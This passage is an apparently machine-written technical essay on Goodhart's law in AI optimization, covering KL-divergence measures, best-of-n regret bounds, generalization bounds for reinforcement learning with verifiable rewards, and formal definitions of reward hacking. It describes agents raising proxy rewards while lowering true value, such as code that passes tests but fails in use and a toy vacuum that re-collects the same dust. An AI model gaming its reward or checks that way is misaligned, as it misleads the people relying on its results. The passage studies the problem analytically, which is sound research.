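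David Manheim, whose taxonomy of Goodhart effects opened this subject, later argued to fellow alignment researcher Abram Demski that ranking all possible states describes gradient descent poorly, because gradient descent examines only the area around its current position and may never compare distant regions. An optimizer that examines one region in fine detail can miss a much better region that a coarser search would find. Demski thought the ranking-based definition still basically made sense as a measure, but that the underlying picture of optimization as random search did not. Manheim agreed that the definition was correct in theory.

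Demski's distinction seems right. Random search only provides the unit of measurement. A result of 20 bits is about as good as the best of a million random draws, however the optimizer found it. But we can't infer from the number of bits how hard the search was or what the optimizer will do next.

The choice of default can also change the measured amount of optimization. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same taco represents very different numbers of bits in the two places. This is less of a problem for a language model, because the model before optimization is an obvious default.

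### KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence uses the same default but compares whole policies. It is the average, over responses the optimized policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. OpenAI, in a post on measuring Goodhart's law, uses this divergence as the amount of optimization done and relates it to Yudkowsky's measure. If a search keeps sampling until a response falls in some target set, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the set's original probability. For a target of the top thousandth, that is about 6.9 nats, or 10 bits.

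Best-of-n has a formula too. Let F be the share of the starting model's responses that score lower than a given response. Choosing the best of n makes that response n·F^(n−1) times as likely. The logarithm of this is ln n + (n − 1)·ln F, and for the winning response ln F averages −1/n, so

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table compares this with the average number of Yudkowsky's bits, ranking responses by proxy score.

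| n | KL divergence in nats | KL divergence in bits | Yudkowsky's bits, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.4 | 16.7 |

For large n, the two measures differ by a constant of about 2.3 bits, and the KL divergence is one nat below ln n. So capacity, bits and KL divergence are nearly the same for best-of-n if ties are rare. In Wahi's toy system with five possible outputs, the top-scoring output started with a probability of 1 in 200. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed ln 200, or 5.3 nats, even though ln n − 1 is about 10 nats at n = 60,000.

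Unlike the capacity of a network, KL divergence increases during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. But the post also warns that "not all nats are equal", and Gao and colleagues found the same in two ways:

- *Different methods.* At the same KL divergence, best-of-n had gone further than reinforcement learning in both improving the gold score and then over-optimizing. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning started with a wider gap and later reached a higher peak.
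- *Different penalties.* Some reinforcement learning runs included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the same KL divergence, they had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, so their gaps were wider.

One reason is that a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. If it learns to open every response with a phrase that the starting model used one time in a thousand, its KL divergence from that model is at least 6.9 nats, even if the phrase changes neither score. A smaller divergence can affect the scores much more if the change targets what they measure.

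It also matters which outputs the proxy gets wrong. Wahi gives the five-output system a second proxy, which overrates a worthless output that the starting model already produces half the time. The gap can reach 0.9 with either proxy, but this takes 5.3 nats with the original, whose worst error is on a rare output, and only 0.69 nats with the second. A developer who stopped at one nat would be fairly safe with the original proxy but could get the worst possible outcome with the second.

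### A regret bound for best-of-n

A theorem by Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, includes the proxy's errors explicitly. Let E be the proxy's largest error on any response, let true values and scores lie between 0 and Rmax, and suppose that the highest proxy score is Rmax. The theorem also uses two *coverage* numbers. C* is one over the starting model's probability of writing a truly best response, and Ĉ is the same for a response with the highest proxy score. Then

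Regret ≤ E·(√Ĉ + √C*) + 2Rmax·√(½ ln(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/n))

The right-hand term accounts for insufficient sampling and shrinks towards zero as n grows. The left-hand term accounts for the proxy's inaccuracy and doesn't depend on n. Coverage is closely related to distance, since ln Ĉ is the KL divergence of a policy that produces only the responses the proxy scores highest.

Wahi's original toy system meets the theorem's conditions, so we can test the bound on it. The largest error is 0.9. The output with the highest proxy score has a starting probability of 0.005, which gives Ĉ = 200, and the truly best output has a starting probability of 0.16, which gives C* = 6.25. The left-hand term is then 0.9 × (14.1 + 2.5), or about 15, although regret can't exceed 0.9 in this system. For a search that always finds the output with the highest proxy score, the supremum argument limits regret to twice the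 largest error, or 1.8. The new bound can't improve on that limit because coverage numbers are never below 1.

The bound also falls steadily as n grows, even after the actual regret in the toy system has reached its low of 0.22 and started rising to 0.80. The theorem correctly separates the error that more sampling removes from the error that remains, but it can't show when to stop sampling.

Aminian and colleagues get a more useful result from *soft* best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(b·score). A large b gives ordinary best-of-n, and b = 0 ignores the scores. Their bound uses a kind of average error instead of the largest error, so errors on rare responses count for less. At b = 5 and unlimited n, the bound for the toy system drops from 15 to about 4.7. The actual regret drops from 0.80 to 0.24, because the search no longer puts all its probability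 on the one badly misscored output.

They also tested soft best-of-n on a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another language model's judgments as the true value. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. Both versions drew the same number of candidates, so ln n could not have predicted the difference.

### Classes that grow during training

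The best reply to the fixed-class objection is to replace the class of everything the network could represent with classes Π(K), each containing every policy within K nats of the starting model. These classes are nested, as in structural risk minimization. As training moves the policy further from the starting model, only larger classes contain it, so capacity seems to increase with training, as the objection requires.

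Whether capacity rises with K depends on how it is measured. Counting policies doesn't help, because Π(K) is infinite for any K above zero. Rademacher complexity does rise with K, but it reaches its maximum of 1 by K = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. To see why, suppose we draw many responses from the starting model, toss a coin for each, and weight each response by how much likelier a policy has made it. A policy that writes only the responses whose coins landed heads matches the coin flips perfectly. About half the responses qualify, so this policy is only about 0.69 nats from the starting model. Beyond that distance, which best-of-n passes at five samples, the complexity stays at 1, so it can't be used to tell a policy at 1 nat from one at 10.

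Coin flips are a poor model of a long search because they have no rare, large values for it to find. Normal errors do. Suppose the proxy's errors on the starting model's responses are normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any policy π at a KL divergence of K and any positive t, a standard inequality gives

average error under π ≤ K/t + (1/t)·ln E₀[exp(t·error)] = K/t + tσ²/2

where E₀ is the average under the starting model. This is the expression behind the finite-class bound, with K in place of ln N, so

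Gap ≤ σ√(2K)

If the errors lie within a range of width M, the same steps show that the gap changes by at most M√(K/2). Wahi derives the same bound using a different argument.

At 10 nats, the bound is 4.5σ, compared with 163,000σ from counting the settings of the smaller GPT-3 network. The bound is close to the actual value for best-of-n. If the responses are equally good and the errors are normal, the best of 60,000 has an expected gap of about 4.3σ. The formula doesn't contain the size of the network, which is consistent with the finding that two policies of different sizes had similar gaps at the same distance.

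But the formula depends on the class only through K, and the inequality holds for each policy at its own KL divergence, so the argument doesn't need a class. The capacity of Π(K) is a function of that divergence. The reply preserves the mathematics of the capacity argument by substituting KL divergence for capacity, but it gives no reason to measure the richness of the policy network.

The bound also inherits the limits of KL divergence. It gives best-of-n and reinforcement learning the same ceiling at the same K, although their gaps differ. Wahi illustrates this with three equally likely outputs, all with a true value of zero, one of which the proxy scores as 1. The starting gap is 1/3. A policy that moves 0.28 nats towards a correctly scored output has a gap of 0.15, while one that moves only 0.013 nats towards the misscored output has a gap of 0.4. The full class Π(0.28) contains a policy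 with a gap of 0.7, very close to the bound, but a search may never move towards it.

A larger class does not have to produce a worse outcome either. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the term that keeps the policy near its starting point, the peak gold rating with the immediate-verdict judge rose from 357 to 1,122. Over the range they tested, letting the policy move further mostly helped.

How much distance is worth having should depend on how much the proxy's training data can reveal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which true values are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the data consist of M comparisons between responses. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that the true value gained over the starting policy is at most

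σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The K comes from applying the inequality above to true values instead of errors. The other quantity comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can do no better than pick the best of those suitable responses, so the finite-class bound applies.

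So a count of options does belong in the formula here, but the options are the responses covered by the data, not the policies the network can represent. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the limit is 8.7 nats. Past that distance, the ceiling on true value stops rising, while the ceiling on the gap keeps rising. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.69 nats of useful distance.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the results are good evidence of slow growth but don't establish the exact formula.

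## Training a language model on tasks with checkable answers

Developers don't need a learned reward model when a program can check the answer. The checker compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs generated code against tests, and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call training on such scores *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The proxy Û is the policy's average reward on the training prompts. The true value U, for now, is its average reward on all prompts from the same source, under the same checker. A gap between them means the policy has fitted the particular prompts it was trained on, as the employment agency could fit its 1,000 records. More prompts should shrink this gap, so capacity bounds should be more likely to work here than in other kinds of language model training.

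### Networks that can fit anything

A network with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 64 billion bits. Memorizing half a million answers of 100 bits each would take less than a thousandth of that. If the class contains a policy that has memorized every training answer and can do nothing else, the largest gap in the class is close to 1, so no bound that holds for the whole class can be much smaller.

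Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary training can reach this extreme. They trained image classifiers on photographs in ten categories, then replaced all the labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. A network with 1.6 million parameters classified every training image correctly both times. Its accuracy on new images was 86% after training on the true labels and 10%, the same as guessing, after training on the random ones. The gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new images was therefore 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the option class was the same.

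*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that computing the exact Rademacher complexity of a modern network is infeasible. But a network that can fit any random labels must have a complexity close to 1, like the agency's class of all rules, so the bound is vacuous.

An obvious repair is to count only the networks that training produces. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) tested a training method that can't fit random labels, and its measured complexity fell towards zero as the training set grew. But for ordinary gradient descent, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this repair can fail. In their examples, every classifier that training produces has an error rate of at most some small ε on new data. Yet for a typical training set, some classifier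 trained on a different sample misclassifies nearly all of that set. That classifier's error on the training set is close to 1 and its true error is at most ε, so a bound on the largest difference between the two must be at least 1 − ε.

This classifier looks worse than it is, the opposite of what Goodhart's law describes. None of the classifiers has a true error above ε, so none can look better than it is by more than ε. However, that reasoning uses the true error rates, which the bound was supposed to establish. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually limit only how much better a classifier can look than it is, are also nearly vacuous in these examples. In experiments on handwritten digits, they found that some published bounds grew as they added training data, while the actual error fell.

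They did not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization, and they noted that some of the better existing bounds held only for a compressed version of the network. Later researchers used compression to prove useful bounds for language models, first in pretraining and then in reinforcement learning. Their results show that bounds for large networks aren't always vacuous, but they don't explain why the uncompressed networks do well on new data.

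### Charging a policy for its length

The finite-class bound divides the allowed probability of failure, δ, equally among N options, so each gets δ/N. The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to at most δ. Suppose that, before seeing any prompts, someone fixes a code that describes each possible policy as a string of bits, and that no string is the beginning of another. If L is the length of a policy's string, the sum of 2^(−L) over all the policies is at most 1, so each policy can have a share of δ·2^(−L).

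Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is far from its expected value. Applying it to each policy with that policy's own share gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every policy at once,

Û − U ≤ √((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

If all N policies have strings of the same length, L is log₂ N and the bound is the same as the finite-class bound. Otherwise, policies with shorter descriptions get smaller penalties. The bound is a simple case of a PAC-Bayes bound, in which a probability distribution chosen in advance sets the penalty for each policy.

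Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adapted this argument to language models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. They split the error into two parts:

- The *extrinsic error* arises because the training prompts may be easier for this policy than new ones.
- The *intrinsic error* arises because a limited number of responses gives only an estimate of the policy's accuracy on those prompts.

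To handle the intrinsic error, they draw the random numbers in advance, as PEGASUS did for simulators. At each step, the model adds a random number to its score for every possible token and writes the token with the highest total. With the right distribution of random numbers, this gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. For k responses to each of n prompts, the bound becomes

Û − U ≤ (1 + 1/√k)·√((L·ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

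The 1 in the first bracket accounts for the extrinsic error and the 1/√k for the intrinsic error. The 2 ln L term comes from marking where the description ends. Zhu and colleagues used 64 responses per prompt, which makes the intrinsic part an eighth of the extrinsic part. More responses would barely help, because only more prompts or a shorter description can reduce the extrinsic part.

### A policy that fits in a kilobyte

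Under the formula, keeping the extrinsic part below 10 percentage points with 456,285 mathematics prompts requires a description of at most about 13,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per prompt. Counting all 64 billion bits of a 4-billion-parameter network would give a penalty of about 220, on a scale where accuracy can't exceed 1.

Zhu and colleagues therefore separated finding a good policy from describing it:

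1. They trained a *teacher* by reinforcement learning, starting from the base model Qwen3.5-4B. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them.
2. They trained a *student* to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on responses that the student itself wrote. The student differs from the base model only through 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 numbers in total.
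3. They rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result.

The description doesn't need to include the base model, since it is the same for every possible student. Each of the four students took up less than a kilobyte. The formula gives the penalties below at 95% confidence. The total also includes the intrinsic part and 2.2 points for estimating accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts.

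| Task | Training prompts | Description, in bits | Extrinsic penalty, in points | Total penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Their guaranteed accuracy, after penalties, was still 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Without the teacher, the guarantee was 15% lower on average. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for the same base model was too long to give a useful bound.

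These guarantees are meaningful for billion-parameter models, unlike those from the older capacity measures. However, the student may have gained many points on database queries just by learning the answer format, since the base model's accuracy was only about 4% and the checker accepted only answers in a strict format.

The totals in the table are also penalties, not measured gaps, and the real gaps are probably much smaller. Each training run used at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64 prompts). Even with separate runs for three learning rates in both phases, training used less than a fifth of each task's prompts, so the student had not been trained on most of the 4,096 prompts in the accuracy estimate.

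If Zhu and colleagues had set aside 4,096 unused prompts and scored the student only on those, they would not have needed a penalty for the student's description length, and the remaining penalty would have been about 2.4 points. They prove a bound of this kind for prompts from a new domain. A description-length bound is more useful when there is too little data to hold any back.

The base model also has to be independent of the prompts, or the capacity measure will leave out the selection that produced the base model. Several of the datasets had been public for years before Qwen3.5 came out, so its pretraining may have included some of the questions. Holding prompts back from the later training wouldn't fix this.

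### Is this still the capacity of a class?

The bound depends on the policy that training found, not on everything the network could express. Zhu and colleagues distinguish "capacity used during search" from "capacity charged to the bound". They can make the teacher as large as they like and train it in any way, because only the student's description enters the formula.

The formula still depends on a class, which consists of every student that the code can describe. With five values per number, the class has about 2^9,335 members. If each member had the same share of the failure probability, the extrinsic penalty would be 8.4 points for mathematics instead of 7.7, and 8.0 for programming instead of 4.9. So nearly all of the improvement over the figure of 220 comes from choosing a small class in advance. Simply counting its members would have given a useful bound, and the unequal shares tighten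 it further.

The bound uses the capacity of a class, but this class is much smaller than the set of policies the network could represent. Its capacity is less convincing as a measure of optimization power, because all four students trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size, yet the longest description is more than twice the length of the shortest. The programming student's description is short because over 80% of its numbers rounded to a value near zero. Training the teacher for longer would leave the class of students unchanged and might lead to a student with a shorter description.

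The description length limits how much the student can have absorbed from its particular prompts. In Russo and Zou's terms, a choice that takes L bits to describe can't carry more than L bits of information about the data, no matter how hard the search was. If each memorized answer took 10 bits, the mathematics student would have room for fewer than 800 of its 456,285 answers.

### Covering the whole class

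*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a bound that applies the same penalty to every policy in the class. The method compares several responses to the same prompt, which may have been generated by an older version of the policy. It adjusts each reward for how much more likely the response is under the current policy than under a reference policy. The loss for the group of responses is zero when all the adjusted rewards are equal.

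Since the class is infinite, they measure it by a *covering number*, 𝒩. This is the number of policies needed so that every policy in the class has nearly the same loss as one of them, within a tolerance η, on every possible group. If losses lie between 0 and Λ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ 2·(training loss) + 4Λ·ln(2𝒩/δ)/n + 3η

for every policy in the class, where n is the number of independent groups. The inequality holds for whichever policy the training picks, even if the optimizer does a poor job. Its penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, because a loss that is never negative and has a small average can't vary much. In return, the training loss counts double.

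Zhang and Zhang then use the loss to bound how far one response from the new policy can fall short of the best of K responses from the older one. This step multiplies the loss by the largest factor by which any response could have become more likely, and that factor can be huge for long responses.

The theorem doesn't give a value for 𝒩. The usual bound comes from laying a grid over the parameters, which makes ln 𝒩 proportional to their number. Even with two values per parameter, ln 𝒩 ≈ 1.2 billion for the smaller of the two models tested, which has 1.7 billion parameters. A default run uses 256,000 groups, so the penalty would be about 18,000 for losses between 0 and 1. For the class of 2^9,335 students and the mathematics prompts, the same formula would give a penalty of about 0.06. The choice of class therefore matters far more than the choice between these two kinds of bound.

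### What happens without the capacity term

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CEC-Zero*, trained language models to correct Chinese spelling. They corrupted clean sentences automatically and rewarded corrections that were close to the original sentence and to the model's other attempts. One of their theorems, titled "Uniform convergence", bounds the difference between the final policy's average reward on N training pairs and its true average:

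|Û − U| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

From this they conclude that with 44 million pairs, the gap is at most 0.0003.

The formula is Hoeffding's inequality for a single policy chosen before anyone sees the data, so it contains no measure of the class. According to the proof, the final policy depends on the data, but the inequality still applies because the policy is fixed once training ends.

This step is a mistake because training selected the policy for doing well on these same pairs. By the same argument, the employment agency's best score among all possible rules would be within 0.09 of the truth, but a useless programme produces a gap of 1.

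With the missing term restored, a gap of 0.0003 with 44 million independent pairs would be justified only for a choice among at most 68 policies listed in advance. Lin and colleagues trained networks with up to 32 billion parameters. For their 14-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, the description-length formula gives a penalty of 42, even though the scale runs only from 0 to 1. By contrast, *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same inequality, notes that it holds only for one fixed parameter setting, and adds a covering argument to extend it to the others.

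The mistake doesn't show that the spelling models overfitted. Their average scores on nine separate test sets were higher than those of all the systems compared, which is much better evidence that they generalize than the theorem is. The mistake is also easy to repair. Training took 30,000 updates with 96 pairs each, so it used at most 2.9 million of the 44 million pairs. The inequality would be valid for the policy's average reward on pairs made from sentences not used to train the policy or choose its settings. A million such pairs, each from a different sentence, would guarantee a gap of at most 0.0014.

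### New prompts under the same checker

Even a correct bound of this kind applies only to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. The spelling theorem is stated for real noisy text, but its training pairs contain artificial errors, and adding more of them would not show how the policy handles the mistakes people make. Zhu and colleagues found that changing the task can matter a great deal. When they tested the database student on mathematics, its guaranteed accuracy was 4 points below the base model's measured accuracy.

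These bounds also treat the checker's result as correct. If a program passes all the available tests but fails in use, it counts as a success in both Û and U, so it adds nothing to the gap between them. The penalties for the four students would therefore be the same however often their checkers were wrong. *VeriBound* (2026), which bounds the errors of reward models trained with formal verification tools, includes a separate term for the tool's inaccuracy, and its bound loosens as the tool becomes less accurate.

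## Optimizing a proxy whose errors do not shrink with data

More training prompts do nothing about a program that passes every test and then fails in use. To count such failures in the gap, let the true value U be what the developer actually wants, and let the proxy Û be the exact average of her score. If she has only a finite sample, an option's measured score can overstate its true value in two ways:

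measured score − U = (measured score − Û) + (Û − U)

The left-hand bracket is *sampling error*. Capacity bounds limit it, and it shrinks with more data. The right-hand bracket is *misspecification error*, which comes from scoring the wrong thing and does not change with more data.

### Fifty plans with the same scores

Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants dust removed from her house and scores each cleaning plan by the grams of dust that enter the bag. She can choose a plan from one of two classes, each with 50 plans that score 51, 52 and so on up to 100. In class A, every plan removes as much dust as it scores. Class B is the same except for the plan that scores 100, which picks up 20 grams, tips them out and vacuums them up again until the same dust has entered the bag five times.

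| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 50 | 50 |
| Highest proxy score | 100 | 100 |
| True value of that plan | 100 | 20 |
| Gap | 0 | 80 |
| Regret | 0 | 79 |

The two classes have the same capacity by any measure that depends only on the number of plans or their scores. If the owner knows the scores exactly, the sampling error is zero in both, and the whole gap of 80 is misspecification error.

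More data can make the outcome worse. Suppose a single run measures each score with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 grams. The finite-class bound limits the expected sampling error of her choice to 28 grams with one run per plan and 2.8 grams with a hundred. But in class B, noise often leads her to pick something other than the tipping plan, so she picks that plan more often as the noise shrinks: about one time in six with one run per plan, nearly three times in four with a hundred, and practically always with ten thousand.

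By the supremum argument, adding plans to a class cannot lower its largest error. Whether and how much that error rises depends on which plans she adds. Adding another thousand honest plans to class A would leave its largest error at zero, while adding the tipping plan alone would raise it to 80.

### When a proxy is safe for a set of policies

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent raises its proxy reward in a way that lowers its true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is impossible whatever path the search takes. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average returns of a policy π under two reward functions. For a given environment and a set of policies Π, they define three terms:

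- The reward functions are *hackable* if Π contains policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Otherwise they are *unhackable*.
- A reward function is *trivial* on Π if every policy in Π has the same return.
- Two reward functions are *equivalent* on Π if they put its policies in the same order.

They assume finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and that the agent can reach every state. Their main theorem covers any Π that contains an *open set* of policies. This means, roughly, that Π contains some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any direction, without leaving Π. If two reward functions are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set, they are equivalent on it. In other words, the only safe proxies are those that never distinguish between policies and those that rank them exactly as the true reward does. (The paper's abstract mentions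 only constant rewards and leaves out the harmless equivalent ones.)

The theorem applies to the set of all stochastic policies because that set contains an open set. It also applies to the set of policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, so ruling out bad policies doesn't help.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues' second theorem gives a safe and useful proxy, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions. A policy's *visit counts* are the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. The corrected theorem holds for any finite set of policies whose visit counts don't all lie on one line. For any reward function R₁, there is then a non-trivial R₂ such that the two are unhackable but not equivalent. The original theorem required only that at least two policies have different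 visit counts. That condition is too weak if the set contains only two policies and R₁ prefers one of them, because any non-trivial R₂ must then either agree with R₁, which makes the two equivalent, or reverse it, which makes them hackable.

The proof gradually turns R₁ into a reward that reverses one of its preferences. Two policies must tie before their order reverses, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that reverses none of R₁'s preferences. The argument fails when Π contains an open set, because any change in the reward's direction, however small, reverses the order of some pair of policies.

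Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives eight policies. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 each, is safe. Any increase in proxy reward adds at least 1 to the true reward, and leaving the kitchen dirty subtracts at most 1, so the true reward cannot fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic alone more than cleaning the other two rooms.

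We can make the two-room proxy hackable by adding a single policy. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. This policy has an average reward of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the two rewards now rank these policies in opposite orders.

Now suppose the robot can clean the whole house, or it can clean just the kitchen with any probability from 0 to 1. The same proxy is safe on this infinite set of policies, because the kitchen policies all tie at zero and cleaning the whole house is best under both rewards. So a set of nine policies can be unsafe while an infinite set is safe. The richness of the class matters here for a reason unrelated to noise, but richness in this sense depends on which combinations of behaviour are available, which counting policies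 doesn't capture.

Hackability also doesn't indicate how much harm to expect. In the example with nine policies, a robot that maximizes the proxy cleans at least two rooms, so its regret is at most 1. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which a search for high proxy reward is unlikely to find.

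*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated under a reference policy, and the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. A reference robot that tosses a coin for each room cleans 1.5 rooms on average. Relative to this reference, the two-room proxy is not hackable, but the attic-only proxy is, because a robot that maximizes it may clean only one room.

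An agent can have the right reward and still plan with the wrong transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the strict definition to this case and finds that reversals are again essentially unavoidable on large policy sets. Finite policy sets offer less protection than they do for rewards, because the corresponding conditions don't guarantee a safe, non-trivial model that ranks policies differently from the true one. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a relaxed form of the problem.

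### Why true reward rises and then falls

Even if a proxy is hackable, a search may not run into a reversal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues follow the search through a polytope of achievable behaviours, a many-sided solid in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Each policy is a point in the polytope, with its visit counts as coordinates, and every corner is a deterministic policy. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the rewards, so each reward function defines a direction in which returns rise fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures misspecification. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

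Suppose a walker in a field with straight fences tries to get as far north as possible, but what matters is how far north-east she gets, so the angle between the two directions is 45°. In the open, each metre north also takes her 0.71 metres towards the north-east. When she reaches a fence, she follows it in whichever direction still leads north.

If the fence is perpendicular to a line pointing 30° east of north, she turns to head 60° west of north. Each metre she walks takes her 0.5 metres further north but 0.26 metres backwards along the north-east direction. If the fence is perpendicular to a line pointing 60° east of north, she heads 30° west of north, and each metre gains her 0.87 metres north and 0.26 metres north-east. In this field, true reward falls after she meets a fence if the proxy makes a larger angle with true reward than with the line perpendicular to the fence.

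With each new fence, she gains less northward distance per metre walked. The fences get closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so true reward is more likely to fall. Capacity stays the same throughout, as in the fixed-class objection.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such falls occur in generated grid worlds, cliff-edge walks, random MDPs and branching trees. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They increased optimization pressure by weakening a term that kept the policy random. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. That figure depends on their mix of environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for systems in use.

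They also varied the features of random MDPs one at a time, which directly tests whether a larger option space leads to a bigger fall. The basic environments had 8 to 64 states and 2 to 16 actions, so the number of deterministic policies ranged from 256 to about 10⁷⁷. The number of states had no significant correlation with the size of the fall. The correlation with the number of actions was −0.06, so more actions went with slightly smaller falls. The correlation with the angle was much stronger, at 0.29, but it explains only 8% of the variation. However, random rewards spread their errors over the whole environment, so a larger environment of this kind doesn't have more of the rare, extreme flaws that a large search might find.

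The geometry also gives a stopping rule. A developer who knows that the angle is at most θ should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. With θ = 45°, the walker would stop at the fence where she gains 0.5 metres per metre and continue past the one where she gains 0.87. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it is pessimistic and lost between 10% and 44% of true reward on average, depending on the environment. It requires an estimate of the angle but not the number of policies.

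### Leaving out something that matters

The angle covers any kind of misspecification. A common kind is a proxy that omits some of what the chooser values, as when a university department counts publications and ignores their significance. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true utility depends on n features of the world and the proxy depends on only some of them. Increasing any feature takes more resources, which are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible value. If a search converges to a state that maximizes the proxy, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest value, because otherwise the search could reduce that feature and use the freed resources to increase one that raises the score.

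This is harmful only if the missing features matter enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had proposed a condition called Compactness, which Neth finds both too weak and too strong. It guarantees harm only when the lowest possible values are low enough, and it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. He suggests two alternatives:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one missing feature is above its lowest value. Maximizing the proxy then falls short of the best possible outcome.
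- *Actual Balance*: some missing feature is above its lowest value now, and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing.

His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. Utility peaks at 6.64, when both features equal 3.32. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. Utility then falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each feature, but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

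We can enlarge the set of feasible states in two ways, by raising the resource limit from 20 to 200 or by letting beauty fall as low as −10:

| Feasible states | Best true utility | True utility when happiness is maximized | Change from a start of 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.64 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| More resources | 13.29 | 7.64 | +1.64 |
| Beauty can fall to −10 | 6.64 | −5.68 | −11.68 |

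Both changes only add options, and both increase regret. But adding resources turns the loss relative to the start into a gain, while lowering the minimum for beauty makes the loss almost seven times as large. The harm depends on whether the new states let the chooser sacrifice more of what the proxy leaves out.

Neth's results concern the long run and don't show how quickly the harm occurs. He accepts that maximizing a proxy may help at first, and suggests stopping when true utility starts to fall. That requires the chooser to notice the fall, which may be hard if she turned to a proxy because she couldn't measure true utility.

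### Larger networks, finer actions and longer training

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the capacity claim almost directly. They defined optimization power as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to", determined by network size, training steps, actions and observations. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments. The networks were small by today's standards, and each learned a single task from scratch.

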